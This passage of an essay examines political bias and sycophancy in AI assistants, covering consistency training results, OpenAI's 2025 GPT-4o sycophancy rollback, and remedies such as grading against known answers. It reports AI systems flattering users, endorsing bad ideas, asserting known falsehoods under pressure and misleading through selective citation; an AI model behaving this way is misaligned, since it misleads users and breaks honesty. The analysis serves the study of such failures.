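| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |

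The trained model beat every leading model tested. It also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test. The prompts in that test are quite different, so the model had learned more than how to answer one set of questions. By contrast, telling Claude to be even-handed made its rhetoric more balanced but its answers less helpful, by about the same amount.

These results are good evidence of equal treatment but much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the reward doesn't separately score whether an answer is true. The midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer is a sensible target when a question depends on values, but it creates false balance when the evidence clearly supports one answer, unless the judge notices and makes an exception. The helpfulness score discourages hedging, but it rewards a model for doing what the user asked, regardless of which side the evidence supports.

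The choice of pairs raises a similar problem. One pair sets veganism against the carnivore diet. If nutritional research supports one diet more than the other, a model that reports this accurately will treat them differently and may look biased.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a skewed pair of prepared answers would give the model a skewed idea of balance, and that the political midpoint isn't always the consensus. They also cite Suyash Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models to be truthful can make them lean left. Quirks in the training data might explain this. But if accurate answers do sometimes lean one way, a developer who trains a model toward the centre will make it less accurate.

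### When users liked the worse model

OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025 after updating GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the standard tests looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

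The update changed other things besides the ratings, so this wasn't a clean experiment. But it shows how a company can override a warning when its other evidence comes from people who judge an answer before finding out whether it was any good. More such ratings would not have helped.

OpenAI's current Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, makes honesty and transparency one of five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and that models should serve what people value. This gives a model a reason to correct a user who wants the truth, even if she would have given flattery a thumbs-up. But the model has to work out what she values, and much of its evidence comes from her instructions and reactions.

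Publishing a standard also doesn't ensure that training will achieve it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic found this by testing honesty directly, which a test of political balance doesn't do.

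### Matching the remedy to the cause

If an assistant panders because its raters can't check its answers, the most direct remedy is to grade it on questions with known answers. This gives it the feedback that keeps Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlet honest. Roughly as many of the correct answers need to please the left as the right, or an assistant could score well just by leaning one way. The method can't settle disputes about values, and it is hardest to use on the questions where pandering is most likely, because nobody has a reliable answer to grade against. Developers could partly get around this by asking about events whose outcomes will soon be known.

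Hiding the user's views from the model addresses sycophancy more directly, since it can't match an opinion it hasn't been given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile increased inappropriate agreement, which suggests that this would help. But the model could still lean toward what most users believe, or avoid answers that would make it look biased. Hiding information can also make the answer worse when it depends on the user's circumstances, and the wording of a question may reveal the user's opinion anyway.

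A company can instead leave the user's views in and ask the same question as people with opposite opinions. This reveals tailoring that no single user could notice, but it won't reveal an error that the assistant gives to everyone. Grading its answer to a user who has expressed no opinion does the reverse. Suppose the correct answer to a question is one that left-wing people usually give:

| Answer to a left-wing user | Answer to a right-wing user | Likely problem | Found by comparing the two answers? | Found by grading the answer to a neutral user? |
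|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Sycophancy | Yes | Not reliably |
| Wrong | Wrong | A right-wing slant, or avoiding answers that look left-wing | No | Yes |
| "The evidence is mixed" | "The evidence is mixed" | False balance | No | Yes |
| Correct | Correct | None | – | – |

A company therefore needs both checks. An assistant that passes both may still look left-wing on this question to someone who judges it only by which side its answer favours.

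Phan and colleagues suggest adapting their training to sycophancy, using one prepared answer that flatters the user and one that contradicts her. The midpoint between them would again be a poor target on factual questions, because if the user is right, the flattering answer is correct and moving halfway toward the contrary answer would make the model less accurate. Consistency training would be more useful if developers combined it with known answers.

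Checkable sources address a different cause: an assistant's report is usually cheap talk. A user who can read the study behind a claim doesn't have to take it on trust, and an assistant suspected of bias can show her the evidence for an unwelcome answer. Vought's rules say agencies may ask about features that make a model cite its sources.

But sources let a reader check only what the assistant chooses to show. In the speed camera example, it could have linked to all four studies and misled the reader just as much. Orzach's solution was for scientists to commit to what they would publish before they saw the results. An assistant could do something similar by stating how it will search for studies, then reporting how many it found on each side, including those it doesn't describe. A user who repeated the search would then find the other six.
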